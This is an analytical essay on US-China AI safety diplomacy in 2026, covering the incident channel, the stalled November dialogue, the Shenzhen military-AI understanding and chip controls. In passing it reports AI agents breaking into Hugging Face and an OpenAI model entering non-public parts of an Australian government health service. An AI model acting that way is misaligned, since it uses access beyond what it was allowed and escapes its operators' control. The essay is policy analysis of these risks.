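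Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. China's one-page statement gave few details. Wu reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the arrangements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This would help if the effort succeeded, because so much of the relationship depends on two leaders who will eventually leave office.

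### What the incident channel leaves open

Bessent says that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning could help the other country protect its networks. It could also stop officials there from mistaking an accident for an attack, a purpose the channel shares with the 1963 hotline. It would do little to stop an AI system from escaping.

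The governments have not said what counts as an incident. Stan reports that in New York the Americans proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House left even that definition out of its list. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each notification would contain.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the threshold is difficult to set. The intrusion did modest damage to one company and was perhaps not a threat to national security, but the agents' behavior made it one of the most important warnings of the year. Basing the threshold on behavior instead of damage would capture such cases, but it might also generate so many alerts that officials stopped paying attention.

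The governments also have not said who would staff the channel. The Treasury negotiated it, and its officials would understand an attack on banks, but they would need technical help to judge whether an AI system was still spreading. The channel would also work only if both sides answered it, and the Center for American Progress, which had recommended such a channel, acknowledged that the two countries have a mixed record with emergency lines. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

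After an alert, the receiving government would want to know which model was involved, what it had taken, and whether the developer had stopped it. No public text obliges the sender to answer. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond, so one could still misread a technical failure as an attack. Full answers could reveal what the model can do. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

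A government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI did not at first recognize the intruders at Hugging Face as its own agents. In a case like that, the most useful first message would come from the victim's government, asking whether the intruder was one of the other side's models. Bessent has described using the channel for warnings about a country's own models, but he has not said whether it would also carry such questions.

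Open models make the phrase "its own models" ambiguous. If a criminal in a third country altered a Chinese model and lost control of it, Beijing might not know about the incident or feel responsible for reporting it. The arrangement also does not cover third countries. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

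None of these gaps is unusual two months after an announcement, and technical staff could fill most of them without political concessions. Until they do, the channel is only a promise to communicate, and nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it would work.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

The dialogue due in November was the obvious place to settle these details. In his November speech, Bessent had put incident alerts, testing and human judgment on its agenda, though China's public summary did not mention testing or human judgment. On November 17, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date.

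There is no clear public sign that officials held a separate session before the end of the month. They may have met without announcing it, or the two governments, which had promised only an "exchange", may count the conversation between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, which He Lifeng attended. The presidents could hardly have settled thresholds and staffing in a meeting that also covered Taiwan, trade and drugs. If that conversation was the promised exchange, the dialogue has so far lacked the detailed technical work its supporters wanted.

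### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump told NBC after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the agreement does not constrain either country. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump repeated his objection to global rules but acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

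The next day, Bessent described something more specific, though his wording varied. According to AsiaOne, he said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. An agreement about any military decision would require a person to be involved when a drone chooses a target, but one about major operations might let the drone choose alone, provided a person had ordered the attack.

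"Involved" is also weaker than "control". A commander who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is involved in each decision without examining any closely. The 2024 statement used "control" but covered only nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account of the meeting, by Yang and Wang, does not mention military AI. It records Xi's general call for human control and an agreement to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", but does not list the plan's contents. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen the same day. They repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, reduces the text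 to four subjects, none of them AI: United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war.

China does not seem to have confirmed the military understanding by early December, but its silence is not a denial. Bessent had also announced the incident channel before Beijing confirmed it, and he was right, though that confirmation came within a week. Xi might have agreed in conversation to a principle that his armed forces would not want in writing. Bessent might also have presented a general remark about human control as a firmer commitment, much as the White House did with the term "super intelligence". The safest conclusion is that the two presidents discussed human involvement in military decisions and that the American side considers it agreed.

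If the understanding is real, it mainly addresses accidental war, which a country could want to prevent without fearing superintelligence. It would also rule out one way of losing control, in which a military system starts a conflict by itself. It might also put a country at a disadvantage, because a force that waits for human approval could be slower than one that does not. But no one has proposed a way to check whether a weapon's software waits for approval, and either side could change that software overnight.

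### The restrictions of November 16

Three days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions cover data centers abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. This closed an important gap, since developers can train models on rented chips.

Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which he described as its second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy, and only with a license. He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build up their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, a promise of more H200s might not persuade Beijing to concede much in a future negotiation. An offer of better chips might, but he said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on those.

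The restrictions, which Washington imposed alone, affect AI capability more directly than anything the two governments agreed on. They could help safety if the United States used a longer lead to slow down, but officials did not present them as part of such a plan. A wider capability gap could make it harder to persuade China to pause, as in the racing model by Roussel and colleagues.

Xi still met Trump three days later and asked for more coordination on AI safety. Beijing evidently did not make relief from chip controls a condition for talking. That is encouraging for people who want to keep AI safety separate from chip controls, but Xi was asking only for communication. He might well want chips in return for agreeing to an actual limit.

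### What each outcome addressed and what it cost

The entries below are judgments, based on what the governments have made public.

| | Main danger addressed | Capability given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Military uses of AI | None |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Accidental nuclear war | None that either side was known to want |
| Busan meeting, October 2025 | None | None |
| Agreement in Beijing to hold talks, May 2026 | Misuse by non-state groups, in the American account | None |
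| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Unspecified risks | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Accidental war, and damage after a loss of control | None, though alerts may reveal some secrets |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Undefined | None |
| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | Accidental war | Perhaps some speed in combat, if both sides comply |
| American chip restrictions, November 2026 (not agreed) | Chinese progress in AI | Computing power for China, and sales for American companies |

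The incident channel comes closest to supporting the argument from shared exposure. The two governments agreed on it after a summer in which AI systems broke into real companies, and it would make little sense unless both thought such incidents could cross borders. But a government that considered permanent loss of control impossible could still want the channel, because an ordinary cyberattack by an unsupervised agent might start a crisis.

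These outcomes also do not rule out shared exposure as a basis for limits, because neither government appears to have asked the other for a limit on its most advanced work. Bessent told an audience on September 8 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In a trust dilemma, that would be the most important belief to check. The Center for American Progress urged the American delegation to ask its counterparts outright whether China was open to pacing AI development. The public accounts of the talks in New York, Washington and Shenzhen do not record anyone asking.

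### Measured against two proposals

The Center for American Progress was trying to get the governments to discuss loss of control directly. It suggested five results for September.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed as the incident channel, with the details undefined |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | No definition announced |
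| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue due by November, with no mention of pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None |
| A presidential statement of concern about misalignment and loss of control | Separate lists that mention only "risks and benefits" |

The talks produced the least demanding of the five proposals and part of another. The most important omission may be a definition that separates real threats from competition. CCTV's first principle had asked for the same distinction, so the two sides had a starting point in common. A definition would also have given the incident channel much of the threshold it lacks. The think tank thought Washington had already moved toward meeting CCTV's second principle, since state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require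 outside audits of advanced AI developers from 2028.

In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had asked only that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, including ways to keep models inside safe environments. Neither side would make its conduct depend on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese open models and access to American models. They rejected a proposal by Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, for modest limits on American capabilities and some constraints on Chinese development. They also thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, which the industry analyst Paul Triolo had suggested, was unrealistic.

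Events since then have mostly matched what MacCarthy and Schonander expected. The two governments agreed on no limits or red lines, and Washington kept chips separate by tightening the controls on its own. They agreed on a crisis channel within three months, faster than MacCarthy and Schonander expected, but without the red lines Triolo wanted. The regular expert meetings at the center of MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal have not visibly begun. Senior economic officials conducted the New York talks, which may have replaced the mismatch at Geneva with a different problem, since both sides sent people with authority but perhaps too few who understood the technology.

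MacCarthy and Schonander's approach avoids the question of parity because neither country has to trade anything. It suits precautions that each country would take regardless, such as better tests. It cannot produce precautions that a country would take only if its rival did the same, such as a mutual pause between equally matched states. They would reply that rivals need some trust before they can discuss such precautions, and that a failed negotiation could end the talks altogether. They allow that restrictions on releasing models might eventually come up. But if AI develops as fast as the people calling for a slowdown expect, gradual confidence-building may take longer than the governments have.

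### The meeting planned for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, they still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires in January. As of December 5, no AI agreement or separate AI agenda for the meeting seems to have been made public. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, so any progress on AI would probably have to come from the two presidents' own meeting.

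The two governments could make some progress without giving up any capability. Naming the officials who will answer the incident channel would let others judge part of September's promise. A Chinese statement confirming the military understanding would let them judge Bessent's account too. If Beijing is still silent after Miami, his account will be harder to rely on.
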